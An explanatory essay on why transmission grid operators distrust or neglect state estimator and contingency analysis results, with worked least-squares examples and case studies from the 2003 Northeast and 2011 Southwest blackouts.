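# Why grid operators distrust real-time contingency analysis and state estimator results

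## What the state estimator and contingency analysis do

Operators of high-voltage transmission grids work in control rooms, away from the equipment. They watch flows and voltages, switch equipment in and out of service and, in an emergency, cut off some customers to protect the rest. They have two linked programs to help them. The state estimator calculates the present condition of the network from imperfect measurements. Real-time contingency analysis (RTCA) starts from that estimate, simulates the loss of each important line, transformer and generator, and lists the limits the network would exceed after each loss. Blackout investigations and interviews describe operators who did not use these programs, did not see their results or did not believe them.

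Control rooms adopted the programs after a blackout in the northeastern United States in 1965. The official inquiry called for computers to give control centres "rapid checks on stable and safe capacity limits" (Wu, Moslehi and Bose, 2005, *Power System Control Centers*). According to *Real Time Grid Management*, the blackout made an energy management system, software that combines such analysis with measurement and remote control, a priority at every utility.

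### Limits, N-1 security and who is responsible

Current heats a power line, which makes the conductor expand and sag towards the trees below. Heat also degrades the insulation inside a transformer. Engineers therefore give each piece of equipment a thermal limit, usually with one rating for normal conditions and a higher one for emergencies. Voltage has to stay within a band because low voltage can lead to an uncontrolled collapse and high voltage can break down insulation. Stability limits cap the power that lines may carry, so that a sudden loss of equipment does not pull voltages down or make generators fall out of step. North American operators call any of these limits a system operating limit (SOL). SOLs whose breach could lead to instability or cascading outages over a wide area are called interconnection reliability operating limits.

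Operators plan for failures that have not happened because one failure can start a cascade. When a line overloads badly enough, protective relays disconnect it, and its power moves at once to other lines, which may then overload and disconnect too. The standard defence is N-1 security, which means the grid must be able to lose any single element without exceeding its limits or collapsing. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) calls for operation in a "preventive mode", because a line or generator can fail at random at any time. A grid may therefore be insecure even when every meter reads normal. After a loss, operators have to identify the new worst contingency and adjust the system to withstand it, and the policy in force in 2003 gave them at most 30 minutes. In a few places they prepare for two simultaneous losses, for instance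 where two lines share a tower and one lightning strike could disable both.

In North America, two kinds of organisation divide this work under standards set by NERC, which the industry founded in 1968 in response to the 1965 blackout. Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*, a review of control-room practice from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), count about 180 transmission operators (TOPs) and 18 reliability coordinators (RCs). A TOP runs a particular transmission system. Its staff switch lines, transformers and voltage-control equipment, and it sets the SOLs for its facilities. An RC oversees several TOPs. It can refuse or delay a planned outage, and the TOPs must follow its directives, because only the RC can see the whole region and the trouble that one system may be causing in another.

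A transmission operator (TOP) and its reliability coordinator (RC) both run contingency analysis, and each commonly has its own state estimator. Timing differences also arise when one control centre passes measurements up to another. The TOP and RC can therefore get different results for the same line at the same moment.

### One cycle, from measurement to decision

NERC requires an assessment at least every 30 minutes, but most utilities run the programs about every five minutes, which leaves time to fix a failed solution before the deadline.

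The cycle begins with SCADA, the system that collects voltages, currents, power flows and circuit breaker positions from substations, typically every two seconds, and carries control commands back to them. Even a small or mid-sized TOP receives thousands of values each time.

Software then has to determine how the network that produced those values is connected. A substation contains many breakers, and their positions determine which lines connect to each other. A topology processor maps the grid for the current cycle by combining the reported positions with the network model, a stored description of equipment, connections, impedances and ratings. If a reported position is wrong, the map contains a topology error, and every later step analyses the wrong network.

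The measurements also disagree with one another. Meters have errors and readings arrive at slightly different times, so the measured power flowing into a station seldom equals the measured power flowing out. In the foreword to Vinnakota and Nuthalapati's *Experiences on Use of State Estimator in Power System Operations* (2024), the power engineer Anjan Bose writes that engineers in the mid-1960s first attempted real-time analysis by feeding measured loads and generation into an ordinary power flow calculation, but the noise kept it from converging on a solution. Bose credits Fred Schweppe of MIT with solving this by finding the set of voltages that best matches all the measurements in a least-squares sense. With this method, each extra measurement improved the fit. From the estimated voltages, the program can calculate the flow on every modelled line, including lines whose meters have failed.

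Control rooms came to rely on the state estimator gradually. Vinnakota and Nuthalapati recall that operators in the early 1980s hesitated to run it because it slowed their SCADA displays. Now a round-the-clock support team responds to even a single failed run, and a longer failure can stop the electricity markets that take their starting data from the estimator.

Real-time contingency analysis (RTCA) starts from the estimated state. The program removes one element from the modelled network, solves for the resulting flows and voltages, compares them with the stored limits, and moves to the next element. The list of contingencies usually covers equipment above about 99 kilovolts, generators of at least 50 megawatts, and pairs of elements that could plausibly fail together. Anderson and colleagues report more than 9,000 contingencies per run for the reliability coordinator (RC) territory that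 covers most of the western United States. A single processor running them in sequence over five minutes would have about a thirtieth of a second for each.

That workload explains why two families of method exist. A full AC solution repeats its calculation until flows and voltages balance everywhere. It covers both real power, which does the useful work, and reactive power, which sustains the electric and magnetic fields in the equipment and largely governs voltage. Approximate methods give up some of this detail for speed. The so-called DC approximation leaves out reactive power, so it can estimate overloads but is no guide to voltage violations. Faster still are precomputed sensitivity factors. A line outage distribution factor, for example, is the fraction *d* of a lost line's flow that moves to some other line, whose new flow is then

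flow after = flow before + *d* × flow on the lost line.

The full AC method's iterations may not converge, a problem the shortcuts avoid. An unsolved contingency can mean that the real grid would suffer voltage collapse, or only that the model contains an error. Operators treat it as a potential collapse and in most cases call an operations engineer to find out which it is.

The software described by Anderson and colleagues labels each contingency that solves. A contingency is "harmful" if the loss would push some equipment above 100% of its rating or some voltage outside its limits, and "potentially harmful" if it would bring a loading to 95% of the normal rating. The operator's display shows the harmful cases as post-contingency violations.

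If the list is empty, the operator need not act until the next run. For an ordinary overload or voltage violation, the operator first judges whether to act. For a predicted voltage collapse or a breach of an interconnection limit, the operator has 15 to 30 minutes to resolve it and usually a written procedure to follow. To resolve a violation, the operator looks for the cause, works out a remedy, tests it against the present state of the grid and the other contingencies, and submits it to the RC for approval. Operators begin with actions that cost the utility nothing, such as switching a capacitor or a line. If these are not enough, they change the output of power stations, which moves the system away from its cheapest operating point. They cut off customers only as a last resort.

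### Two lines at 70%

Anderson and colleagues illustrate the last steps with a training simulator. Three lines join the Seattle and Renton substations on a synthetic grid called Cascadia. Line 3 is out of service, and lines 1 and 2 each carry about 70% of their thermal limit. Nothing is overloaded, but an experienced operator asks what would happen if either line tripped, and works out mentally that the other would have to carry both loads, about 140% of its limit. The operator then checks the RTCA display, which shows an overload of 34.8%, or a loading of 134.8%.

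The PNNL review does not explain the 5.2-point gap, but it may arise because power in a meshed network divides among all available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance. When line 1 trips, most of its flow moves to line 2, the remaining path with the lowest impedance, and the rest travels from Seattle to Renton through other substations. If both lines started at exactly 70%, line 2 picked up 64.8 of the 70 points that line 1 had carried. The distribution factor is then 64.8 / 70, or about 0.93, whereas the mental estimate effectively uses a factor of 1. A factor of 0.93 means that the other paths together have about twelve times the impedance of line 2.

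Imprecise reading may also contribute, because the operator estimates the 70% from the thickness of a bar on the screen, and two lines at 67.4% would give 134.8% with no detour. Another possible factor is that a full AC solution includes the changes in voltage and reactive power after the trip, which simple addition leaves out.

The difference between 134.8% and 140% does not affect the decision, because both call for action. It would matter nearer the limit. With each line at 51% and the same distribution factor, mental arithmetic gives 102%, a violation, while the program gives about 98%, only a "potentially harmful" case. Operators can usually judge the direction of an effect without help, as Anderson and colleagues observe, but its size is hard to estimate when the grid is in an unusual condition. A wrong answer from the program would also be hardest to catch by rough calculation in those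 conditions.

### A statement about an event that has not happened

Contingency analysis predicts that line 2 will carry 134.8% of its limit if line 1 trips while the system is in its present state. Line 2 is now carrying 70%, which an operator can confirm from its meter. Operators can check the estimator's output against meter readings, but they can test the prediction only if line 1 trips, and on most days it does not. If an operator has meanwhile moved generation to remove the violation, even a trip will not show whether the original warning was right.

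Acting on contingency analysis results can mean cutting power to customers. In June 2022, during record heat, a windstorm disabled more than 40 transmission lines in Ohio. The transmission operator and the reliability coordinator studied combinations of as many as five losses and ordered 500 megawatts of load shedding to prevent a cascade that had not begun. Anderson and colleagues present the case as a success, and it may well have been one, although nobody can observe what would have happened without the load shedding.

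RTCA calculates only the settled state after a loss and assumes that the grid reaches it safely, but losing a large generator or a major tie-line can set off oscillations that split the system. The program checks flows against limits that engineers have stored in advance and cannot calculate new ones as conditions change. It also generally does not follow a cascade. In the Cascadia example, the calculation stops with line 2 at 134.8%, and the operator has to infer that relays would disconnect line 2 as well. RTCA can also miss the effects of remedial action schemes, which automatically trip generation or load when set conditions occur. A brief dip in voltage may trigger such a scheme on the real grid, but RTCA computes only the recovered voltage and so does not simulate the scheme's action.

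Errors from earlier in the chain also affect RTCA. It needs an estimator solution that is valid, or at least close enough for RTCA to solve, along with correct impedances, switch positions and generation values. *Real-time Assessments* (Calhoun and Thiry, 2021), a presentation on a joint review by U.S. federal regulators and NERC, identifies loss of situational awareness as the risk posed by outages of the energy management system. Staff generally notice an outage, but they may miss a wrong input because every program can keep running and every solution can still converge.

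Suppose SCADA reported line 3 on the Cascadia grid as closed when it was open, and the estimator accepted the report. The model would spread the same power over three lines, at roughly 47% each. In the simulation, losing any one line would leave the other two at about 70%, so RTCA would list no violation even though a single trip would cause a severe overload on the real grid. If line 3 were instead in service but modelled as open, RTCA would show a 34.8% overload that no single trip could cause.

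## Distrust, disuse and inattention in the record

An operator who knows that the model has the wrong status for a line is right to disregard an overload on the RTCA display. An investigator would later find only that the display showed an overload and nobody acted. The record would look the same if the operator had never opened the display, or had believed the result and taken the risk. Blackout reports tend to group all these cases under one heading, such as the "inadequate situational awareness" that the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force listed among the causes of the 2003 blackout. The cases need different remedies, because correcting the model does not help an operator who is not looking at the screen, and an audible alarm does little for one who has good reason to think the result is false.

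### Five ways a result goes unused

| Failure | What happens | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | The operator sees the result and thinks it wrong | The operator's own account, or a log of the operator checking the result and rejecting it |
| Inattention | The program produces a result and the operator does not look at it | Screen layouts, display logs, interviews |
| Accepted risk | The operator or the utility believes the result and chooses not to act unless the contingency happens | A plan for acting afterwards, or repeated inaction on a warning that staff knew about |
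| No working tool | The utility never put the program into service, or the program has stopped solving | Records of installation and of failed runs |
| Idle tool | The program could run, but nobody runs it | Run logs, shift routines |

Disbelief can also cause some of the other failures. Operators who have learned that the results are often wrong may stop opening the display, and a utility whose staff ignore a program may stop running or repairing it. But a busy shift or a badly arranged screen can also cause inattention, and a program can go unused because nobody was assigned to run it. An operator's actions are therefore weak evidence of disbelief unless there is also some evidence of what the operator thought.

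The usual terms for such problems come from *Humans and Automation*, a 1997 paper by the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. "Use" is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is relying on it too much, so that the operator stops monitoring or lets the machine's output replace judgement. "Disuse" is neglecting or underusing it, which they attribute most often to false alarms. "Abuse" occurs when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with the result.

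Disuse, in this sense, can cover disbelief, inattention and a tool left idle. The word describes behaviour, so a finding of disuse doesn't establish the cause. Accepting a risk is not disuse, because an operator who plans around a result has used it. Lacking a working tool is not disuse either, because the operator has nothing to neglect. "Abuse" is a better description when a utility installs a program but provides no reliable way for its warnings to reach the operator.

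### What operators told interviewers

The most direct evidence of disbelief comes from interviews with control-room staff. Whitely, Isenmonger and Eto (2013), in *Perspectives on Real-Time Grid Operating Technologies to Manage Reliability*, a study for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, asked why utilities had still not universally adopted the recommendations that followed the 2003 blackout. The interviewees, mostly grid operators, operating engineers, managers and directors, worked at 11 firms in western North America, including the region's reliability coordinator, the California Independent System Operator and two companies that run power stations.

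The interviewers agreed not to attribute anything they heard and did not verify it independently. They describe the 11 firms as not statistically representative and the information on current practice as illustrative at best. The interviews are therefore good evidence that some staff in the region gave certain reasons for doubting the tools, but they do not show how many operators shared those doubts or how often anyone disregarded a result.

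Whitely and colleagues found that operators sometimes did not rely on the state estimator and RTCA because they believed the results gave no useful guidance. The interviews yielded three reasons:

- The network model contained known inaccuracies, above all in how it represented remedial action schemes.
- The model had the wrong topology, partly because many switches have no telemetry. The model assumes that such a switch is closed unless someone in the control room enters its true position.
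- Real-time data on neighbouring grids was missing or hard to obtain.

"No useful guidance" could mean that a result is false, or that it is true but gives the operator nothing to act on. All three reasons concern accuracy, so they amount to disbelief in the strict sense.

Operators can come to doubt RTCA when it leaves out a remedial action scheme. If the scheme would relieve an overload almost at once, RTCA still lists the overload, although the operator knows it would not last. Whitely and colleagues report that in such cases the operator turns to direct measurements, often on the simpler SCADA displays. Those measurements cover only the present, so an operator who relies on them instead of RTCA has to judge the next contingency unaided.

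The operators in these interviews could name the defects that made them doubtful. When such a defect makes a result wrong, operators are right to disregard the result, and this should not be called "disuse" because relying on the result would not have helped. The danger is that doubt about a few contingencies spreads to the whole list. Whitely and colleagues suggest that this happens when they write that where the modelling is imperfect the results are "worthless and ignored". They judged that many organisations' data was not yet good enough for RTCA to be useful.

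Interviewees at several larger organisations, by contrast, described settled procedures for updating the model and recording switch positions, and said their operations staff valued the results. This suggests that trust was tied more closely to how well the model was maintained than to general attitudes to computers. However, the same people described both the maintenance and the trust, and nobody measured either.

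One small transmission operator gave a different reason for going without the tools. Its staff would install a network model and the associated programs if forced to, but saw little use for them because their system had few possible configurations and they knew all of them well. They expected to learn nothing from the programs, which is different from expecting wrong results. Whitely and colleagues thought these operators quite capable of running the system reliably. In the terms of the table, this utility chose to have no working tool. That choice did harm only if RTCA would have caught something that experienced staff would miss. The interviewers could not identify the size at which a system becomes too large for one person to know this well.

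### Imperial Irrigation District, 8 September 2011

One of the best-documented cases of an unused RTCA result comes from the control room of Imperial Irrigation District (IID), a public utility in southeastern California that was not among the firms interviewed. At 15:27:39 on 8 September 2011, a 500-kilovolt line in Arizona, Hassayampa–North Gila, tripped during maintenance work. Within 11 minutes, a cascade of outages had cut off power to about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and the Mexican state of Baja California.

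Part of the cascade ran through two IID transformers at the Coachella Valley substation, which linked the utility's 230-kilovolt and 92-kilovolt networks. Forty-four minutes before the line tripped, IID's RTCA results showed that losing one of these transformers would load the other to about 139% of its normal rating. The ratings, in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit that takes in both real and reactive power, show how serious that was:

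| Level | MVA | Share of normal rating |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rating | 150 | 100% |
| Emergency rating | 165 | 110% |
| Setting at which a relay disconnects the transformer | 190.5 | 127% |
| Loading predicted after loss of the other transformer | about 209 | about 139% |

The second transformer would therefore have disconnected itself soon after the first.

Nobody in the control room saw the result. IID's software had no audible alarm or pop-up for a predicted overload. It marked the overload with a colour code on a page that the operator had to open. IID's operators did not keep the RTCA display on screen, and the operator on duty did not open the page. The program had worked and its result was available, so the operator's failure was inattention. The display's design made inattention likely, so the case is close to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse.

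When the Arizona line tripped, part of its flow shifted onto IID's network and raised both transformers to about 130% of their normal rating. Relays disconnected both within 40 seconds. The RTCA result had been for the loss of a transformer rather than the line, and IID's model covered too little of its neighbours' systems to study the loss of the line accurately. But IID could have reduced the loading on the transformers by starting more local generation, which would have helped in either event.

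The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much lower the loading needed to be. Shortly before the Arizona line tripped, each transformer was carrying about 83% of its normal rating. If the loading was the same when RTCA produced its result, a rise from 83% to 139% means that losing one transformer would have shifted about two-thirds of its load to the other. To keep the remaining transformer below its 127% relay setting, IID would have had to bring each transformer down to about 76%, a cut of some 11 MVA apiece. Losing the Arizona line would then have raised their loading to about 123%, also below the setting. The estimate is rough because new generation would have changed how the flows divided, but it supports the official investigators' view that acting on the RTCA result might have saved both transformers.

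An operator who had opened the page might still have done nothing. On several days that summer, RTCA had shown that losing one Coachella Valley transformer would overload the other, and IID had not started extra generation in advance. Its plan was to wait for the first transformer to fail and then start generation to relieve the second. Such a post-contingency plan can be sound if the equipment can tolerate the overload for long enough. On most of those days, the predicted overload was small enough to leave IID just enough time. The investigators identified at least two days, including 8 September, when the overload was too large for the plan to work. No transformer failed on the earlier day.

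IID also knew from its advance study for 8 September that losing both transformers would bring a third, at Ramon, to its trip point and overload a tie line towards San Diego. The investigators found no indication that IID would have acted before a failure even if the operator had seen the RTCA result.

This history is evidence that IID accepted the risk, not that it disbelieved the RTCA results. A plan to start generation after the first transformer fails makes sense only if the planners expect the second to overload. IID misjudged how much time it would have to respond. An emergency rating suggests that operators will have some minutes, but these relays were set only 17 percentage points above that rating and, on the day, tripped in less than 40 seconds. RTCA showed the predicted loading but not how long the relays would allow it to last.

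The IID case therefore shows that the operator on duty was inattentive and that the utility routinely accepted risk. The investigators described nobody who saw the result and doubted it, so the case alone does not show disbelief. Operators might plausibly have stopped opening the page because the same overload had appeared so often without consequence, but the investigators did not report asking about this.

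Shorter accounts omit the distinction. *Sequence of Events* (2012), a fact sheet from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), states that IID "did not act on this RTCA result". This is accurate, but a reader could easily think an operator saw the warning and dismissed it.

IID later agreed to pay a $12 million civil penalty in a settlement that FERC approved in its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2014). Whitely and colleagues, writing before regulators had set any penalty, expected fines to show utility managers what better practices were worth. A fine gives managers a reason to correct a failure, but they still have to identify which failure they have. IID first required operators to keep the RTCA display open at all times and worked with a vendor on an audible alarm. These changes address inattention but would not alter a decision to wait until the first transformer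 had failed.

Two other utilities involved in the same blackout had no working state estimator or RTCA that afternoon, so their operators had no current results of their own to trust or distrust. The Lower Colorado office of the Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency, had lost RTCA when its state estimator stopped solving, and it did not ask the reliability coordinator to monitor its system instead. Arizona Public Service, which operated the line that tripped, had neither program in operation and relied on a manual of earlier studies.

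### FirstEnergy, 14 August 2003

FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility on whose lines the 2003 blackout began, had both a state estimator, which ran every 30 minutes, and contingency analysis. According to an endnote in the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's report, FirstEnergy said it had had problems running contingency analysis automatically since installing the system in 1995. Operators or engineers ran the analysis manually instead, and the company expected them to do so whenever they had questions about the state of the grid.

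According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), FirstEnergy's operators did not look at contingency analysis results at any time that day and did not routinely run such studies on shift. They ran none after losing a large generator, Eastlake 5, at 13:31, or after losing the first of three major lines at 15:05.

The evidence does not settle whether the tool was idle or the operators were inattentive. Both investigations concluded from interviews with FirstEnergy staff that the contingency analysis model was probably running that afternoon but that nobody consulted it. If so, results may have been available to the operators. Yet NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* lists among the causes the lack of an effective analysis that repeated automatically and the lack of any practice of running it manually as an effective alternative. The second cause seems inconsistent with the company's account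 of manual runs. Most likely, staff could run the program when they chose but did not do so routinely. In that case, FirstEnergy's ordinary practice is best described as leaving the tool idle, even if the program was running that afternoon.

The task force made a similar pair of findings. It listed FirstEnergy's failure to use its state estimation and contingency analysis tools as a violation of NERC policy. Separately, it found that staff had not ensured that RTCA was functional and effective, so they may not have had an adequate tool to use.

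Relying on manual runs had a weakness that afternoon, because a run soon after the loss of Eastlake 5 might well have shown nothing wrong. NERC's investigators simulated more than 800 contingencies for conditions at 15:05, just before the first line failed, and none produced a violation. Once that line, Harding–Chamberlin, touched a tree and tripped, the loss of a second line, Hanna–Juniper, would have pushed a third beyond its emergency limit. Hanna–Juniper tripped at 15:32, so a warning could have given the operators at most 27 minutes.

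FirstEnergy's operators did not know that the first line was out of service, because their alarm software had stopped working shortly after 14:14. They were supposed to run contingency analysis when they had questions about the grid, but without alarms they lacked the most obvious reason to have any. MISO, their reliability coordinator, could not warn them because its own state estimator was out of action for most of the afternoon. Repeating the analysis every 5 to 15 minutes, the interval NERC describes, would have removed the need for a prompt, but the results might still have been wrong. The task force could not determine whether FirstEnergy's estimator and contingency model were receiving accurate updates on the state of the system, so a run at 15:10 might have treated the lost line as still in service.

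If operators disbelieved the program's results, the most likely reason is the trouble since 1995. After eight years of problems, they could have decided that the program was not worth opening. But the endnote is about the program's automatic operation and does not specify whether it failed to run, ran late or gave wrong answers. FirstEnergy also kept the program for manual use, which suggests that someone there considered its answers usable. The evidence is consistent with disbelief in the results, but it includes no account of an operator rejecting one.

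Operators outside FirstEnergy showed something closer to doubt about a calculated remedy. At 15:35 a neighbouring company, American Electric Power (AEP), asked the reliability coordinator PJM to cut scheduled power transfers to provide 350 megawatts of relief for an overloaded line that AEP shared with FirstEnergy. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 megawatts, so the operators tried to confirm why they suddenly needed so much before they went ahead. The line tripped for good about six minutes later. The check was reasonable and probably made little difference, because the task force calculated that the cuts would hardly have reduced the overload.

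The well-documented disbelief in FirstEnergy's control room was about telephone reports. AEP called at 14:32 to report that the shared line had briefly tripped, and called again at 15:19 to confirm it. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had received no alarm and saw no problem. The task force concluded that the operators did not believe AEP's and MISO's reports of line failures until 15:42. They had relied on the silence of a failed alarm system, which is misuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, while contingency analysis went unused. Knowing that the alarms could fail did not prevent this reliance. FirstEnergy staff told investigators that the alarm software had failed before, and one man with experience as a real-time operator said its failure that day did not surprise him.

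## When the state estimator fails or gets the network wrong

MISO's state estimator was out of action for most of the afternoon of 14 August 2003 because its model had the wrong status for two power lines, neither of which belonged to FirstEnergy. A wrong line status can stop an estimator from solving. It can also produce a poor fit to the measurements, which the software flags, or a good fit to the measurements based on the wrong network.

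### Fitting the measurements

The estimator estimates the voltage at every bus, a point in a substation where lines and transformers join. Each voltage has a magnitude and an angle, which is its timing relative to the voltage at a reference bus. The reference angle is zero by definition, so a network of N buses has 2N − 1 unknowns, which together make up the state, *x*.

The measurement model is

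z = h(x) + e

Here *z* is the list of measurements, *h(x)* is the list of readings that perfect meters would give if the state were *x*, and *e* is the list of meter errors. The form of *h* comes from the network model. For a line with reactance *X* and negligible resistance, for example, the real power flow is

P = V₁V₂ sin(θ₁ − θ₂) / X

where *V* and *θ* are the voltage magnitude and angle at each end. If the model has the line open, the calculated flow is zero whatever the voltages are.

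Weighted least squares chooses the state that minimises

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

A residual is the difference between a measured value and a calculated one, and *σᵢ* is the standard deviation of the error in meter *i*. Dividing by *σᵢ²* gives accurate meters more influence than poor ones. In his foreword to the book by Vinnakota and Nuthalapati, Bose writes that engineers also adjust the weights to balance well-metered parts of the network against poorly metered ones, and that tuning a newly installed estimator became an art.

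Because *h* contains sines and products of voltages, no formula gives the minimum directly. The program starts from a guess, often the previous solution, and approximates *h* by straight lines around it. If *H* is the matrix of slopes ∂h/∂x and *R* is the diagonal matrix of the variances *σᵢ²*, each step solves

(Hᵀ R⁻¹ H) Δx = Hᵀ R⁻¹ (z − h(x))

and adds *Δx* to the state. The program then recalculates *H* and repeats. It stops when the largest element of *Δx* falls below a set tolerance, say 0.001 radians for angles and 0.001 of nominal for voltages. If that has not happened after a set number of steps, it abandons the run.

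When the data are consistent, the estimator converges quickly. Suppose a line can carry at most 1,000 MW in the formula above and its meter reads 500 MW. If the estimator starts from an angle difference of zero, its first step is 28.6°, its second adds 1.3° and its third adds less than 0.01°. The result is 30°, whose sine is one half.

Each step has a unique solution only if the measurements determine every unknown, a condition engineers call observability. This requires at least 2N − 1 measurements, but that many may not be enough, because duplicate meters at one substation may not help determine the voltage at another. Where meters are missing, engineers can supply pseudo-measurements, such as the typical load at that hour, with a large *σ* so that they have little influence on the rest of the fit.

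### Looking for bad data

When there are more measurements than unknowns, the program can test the fit. If the meter errors are independent and normally distributed with the assumed standard deviations, the minimum value of *J* approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns. With good data, *J* would exceed the 95th percentile of that distribution in only 5% of runs, so a higher value suggests an error, though the test does not show where it is.

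To find the error, the program calculates a normalised residual for each measurement:

rᵢᴺ = |zᵢ − hᵢ(x)| / √Ωᵢᵢ, where Ω = R − H (Hᵀ R⁻¹ H)⁻¹ Hᵀ

The matrix *Ω* holds the variances that the residuals should have if the data are good. These variances are smaller than those of the meters, because the fit moves towards each measurement. Under a common rule, a normalised residual above 3 is suspect. The program deletes the measurement with the largest normalised residual, refits the rest and repeats until none exceeds the threshold.

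When there is a single bad meter among plenty of good ones, it has the largest normalised residual, and deleting its measurement restores a good fit. But if a measurement is the only source of information about some part of the state, the estimator always fits it exactly, so its residual is zero however wrong it is.

Both tests assume that *h* is correct. When the measurements disagree with the network model, the procedure blames the meters.

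### A line that is open but modelled as closed

Two identical lines, A and B, run between the same two substations. Line B is open, but the model has it closed. The meters correctly read 100 MW on line A, zero on line B and 100 MW for the total leaving the substation.

For simplicity, treat the flow as proportional to the angle difference. Two identical closed lines then have to carry the same flow, *f*, so the model predicts readings of *f*, *f* and 2*f*. With equal weights, the best fit is

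f = (1 × 100 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 100) / (1² + 1² + 2²) = 50 MW

The estimator therefore puts 50 MW on each line, including the one that is open. If each meter has a standard deviation of 2 MW, the tests give these results:

| Measurement | Reading (MW) | Fitted value (MW) | Residual (MW) | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line A | 100 | 50 | 50 | 27.4 |
| Line B | 0 | 50 | −50 | 27.4 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

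For each line measurement, *Ωᵢᵢ* is 4 × (1 − 1/6), or 3.33. Its square root is 1.83, and 50 divided by 1.83 is about 27. *J* is 1,250, far above the 95% chi-square threshold of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom, so the test clearly shows that something is wrong.

The search for the error then goes astray. The two line meters tie for the largest normalised residual, so the program has no basis for choosing between them, and deleting either one does not cure the fit:

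| Measurement deleted | Fitted flow on each line (MW) | Fitted total (MW) | J | 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100 | 1,250 | 5.99 |
| Line A | 40 | 80 | 500 | 3.84 |
| Line B | 60 | 120 | 500 | 3.84 |
| Lines A and B | 50 | 100 | 0 | No test possible |

After one deletion, the two remaining measurements have equal normalised residuals of about 22, so the program again has to delete one arbitrarily. The last measurement then fits perfectly because there is no other reading to check it against. The program estimates the same flow on both lines, either zero, 50 or 100 MW, depending on which meter's reading is left. This solution is wrong, but it no longer shows any conflict because the program has discarded two correct readings. Changing the status of line B to open would have matched all three readings.

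An operator might spot the error faster. Anderson and colleagues describe operators scanning their displays and asking simple questions, such as whether a line with zero flow has an open breaker and whether the power entering a bus equals the power leaving it. Here, the first question would lead the operator to line B, but the second would reveal nothing because 100 MW both enters and leaves the bus. Software can make similar comparisons before the estimator runs. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, checks topology consistency when it tests incoming data, according to a chapter in Vinnakota and Nuthalapati.

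The same error is much harder to detect when the lines carry little power. If they carry *F* megawatts in total, *J* equals *F*²/8, ignoring meter noise. Below about 7 MW the fit passes the chi-square test, and below about 11 MW neither line has a normalised residual above 3. A wrong status could therefore go unnoticed overnight and cause trouble only when the flow rises in the morning.

Contingency analysis inherits the mistake. Suppose each line has a limit of 120 MW and the two lines are a town's only supply. RTCA simulates the loss of line A by moving its 50 MW to line B, which then carries 100 MW, or 83% of its limit, so the display shows no violation. But line B is actually already open, so losing line A would black out the town. If the town had other supplies, the 100 MW would move to them, and RTCA would not have tested whether they could carry it.

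If the limit were 90 MW, RTCA would report that losing line A would load line B to 111% of its limit, which cannot happen. Line A would already be at 111% of its own limit, but the estimator would show it at 56%. Operators could miss this real overload unless they compared the estimate with the SCADA reading, and the mismatch would give them good reason to distrust the results for the whole corridor.

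### No solution, a poor fit or a wrong answer

An estimator fails to solve when the network is unobservable or the iteration does not converge. Least squares ensures that some state fits best, but the iteration may not reach it. Suppose the line in the earlier example, which can carry at most 1,000 MW, has a parallel line that is in service but missing from the model, and a meter reads their combined flow as 1,200 MW. No angle difference across the modelled line can reproduce that reading. The estimated angle difference alternates between about 69° and 111° and never converges.

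Staff can see when a state estimator run has failed. After a failed run, RTCA has no current state to start from, so its last results grow older while the grid changes.

In other cases the iteration converges, but the solution differs from the data by more than an acceptable amount, as in the first fit to lines A and B. Control-room software labels this a solution with a high mismatch, and RTCA may still run from it. Operators may then receive a full list of post-contingency violations calculated from a state the software has flagged as doubtful.

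A state estimator can also converge on a wrong solution that passes every test. Examples are the topology error between lightly loaded lines and the fit after the program has deleted two good readings. Operators told Whitely and colleagues that wrong topology was one reason they doubted their tools, but an error that nobody notices leads operators to trust the tools too much.

A state estimator with incorrect data on system elements can still converge, as the arithmetic above shows. An explanatory box in the report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force says that it will not, but the report's chronology of MISO's afternoon includes a run that reached a solution with a high mismatch, followed later by a series of runs that failed.

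### MISO on 14 August 2003

MISO usually ran its state estimator every five minutes and RTCA less often. It regarded both as still under development. The estimator was supposed to receive line statuses from MISO's region automatically, but each line needed matching names and a configured link, and staff had not finished setting up the links.

At about 12:15 the estimator produced a solution with a high mismatch. An analyst traced the problem to Bloomington–Denois Creek, a 230-kilovolt line belonging to the utility Cinergy. The line was out of service, but it had no automatic link, so the model still had it in service. The analyst corrected the status and obtained a good estimator solution at 13:00 and a good RTCA solution at 13:07.

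To work on the problem, the analyst had turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. He forgot to turn it back on and went to lunch, thinking the system was working again. At 13:31 FirstEnergy lost its Eastlake 5 generator, and MISO's tools did not run.

At 14:02 a second line, the 345-kilovolt Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio, touched a tree and tripped. It belonged to Dayton Power and Light, whose reliability coordinator was PJM, not MISO. The line affected flows in MISO's region, but MISO's estimator didn't receive its status automatically either. With the trigger off, the estimator wasn't running automatically, so no failed run gave anyone a reason to look for a missing line.

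At about 14:40, staff discovered that the estimator was not running automatically. They turned the trigger back on, but the estimator failed to solve. By 15:09 a system engineer had identified the Stuart–Atlanta line as the likely cause and told the MISO operator, who mistakenly replied that the line was in service. The engineer kept trying to get a solution with the line modelled as in service until about 15:29, when the operator called PJM to check. Staff used PJM's information to change the line's status to out of service, and the estimator solved.

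They then ran RTCA by hand and got a solution at 15:41, the first in more than two and a half hours. By then FirstEnergy had lost two major lines and was losing a third. Full automatic operation returned by 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began. The task force gives 15:34 as the end of the failure in its overview and 16:04 in its detailed account, probably because the estimator recovered at 15:34 and both programs were back to normal operation by 16:04.

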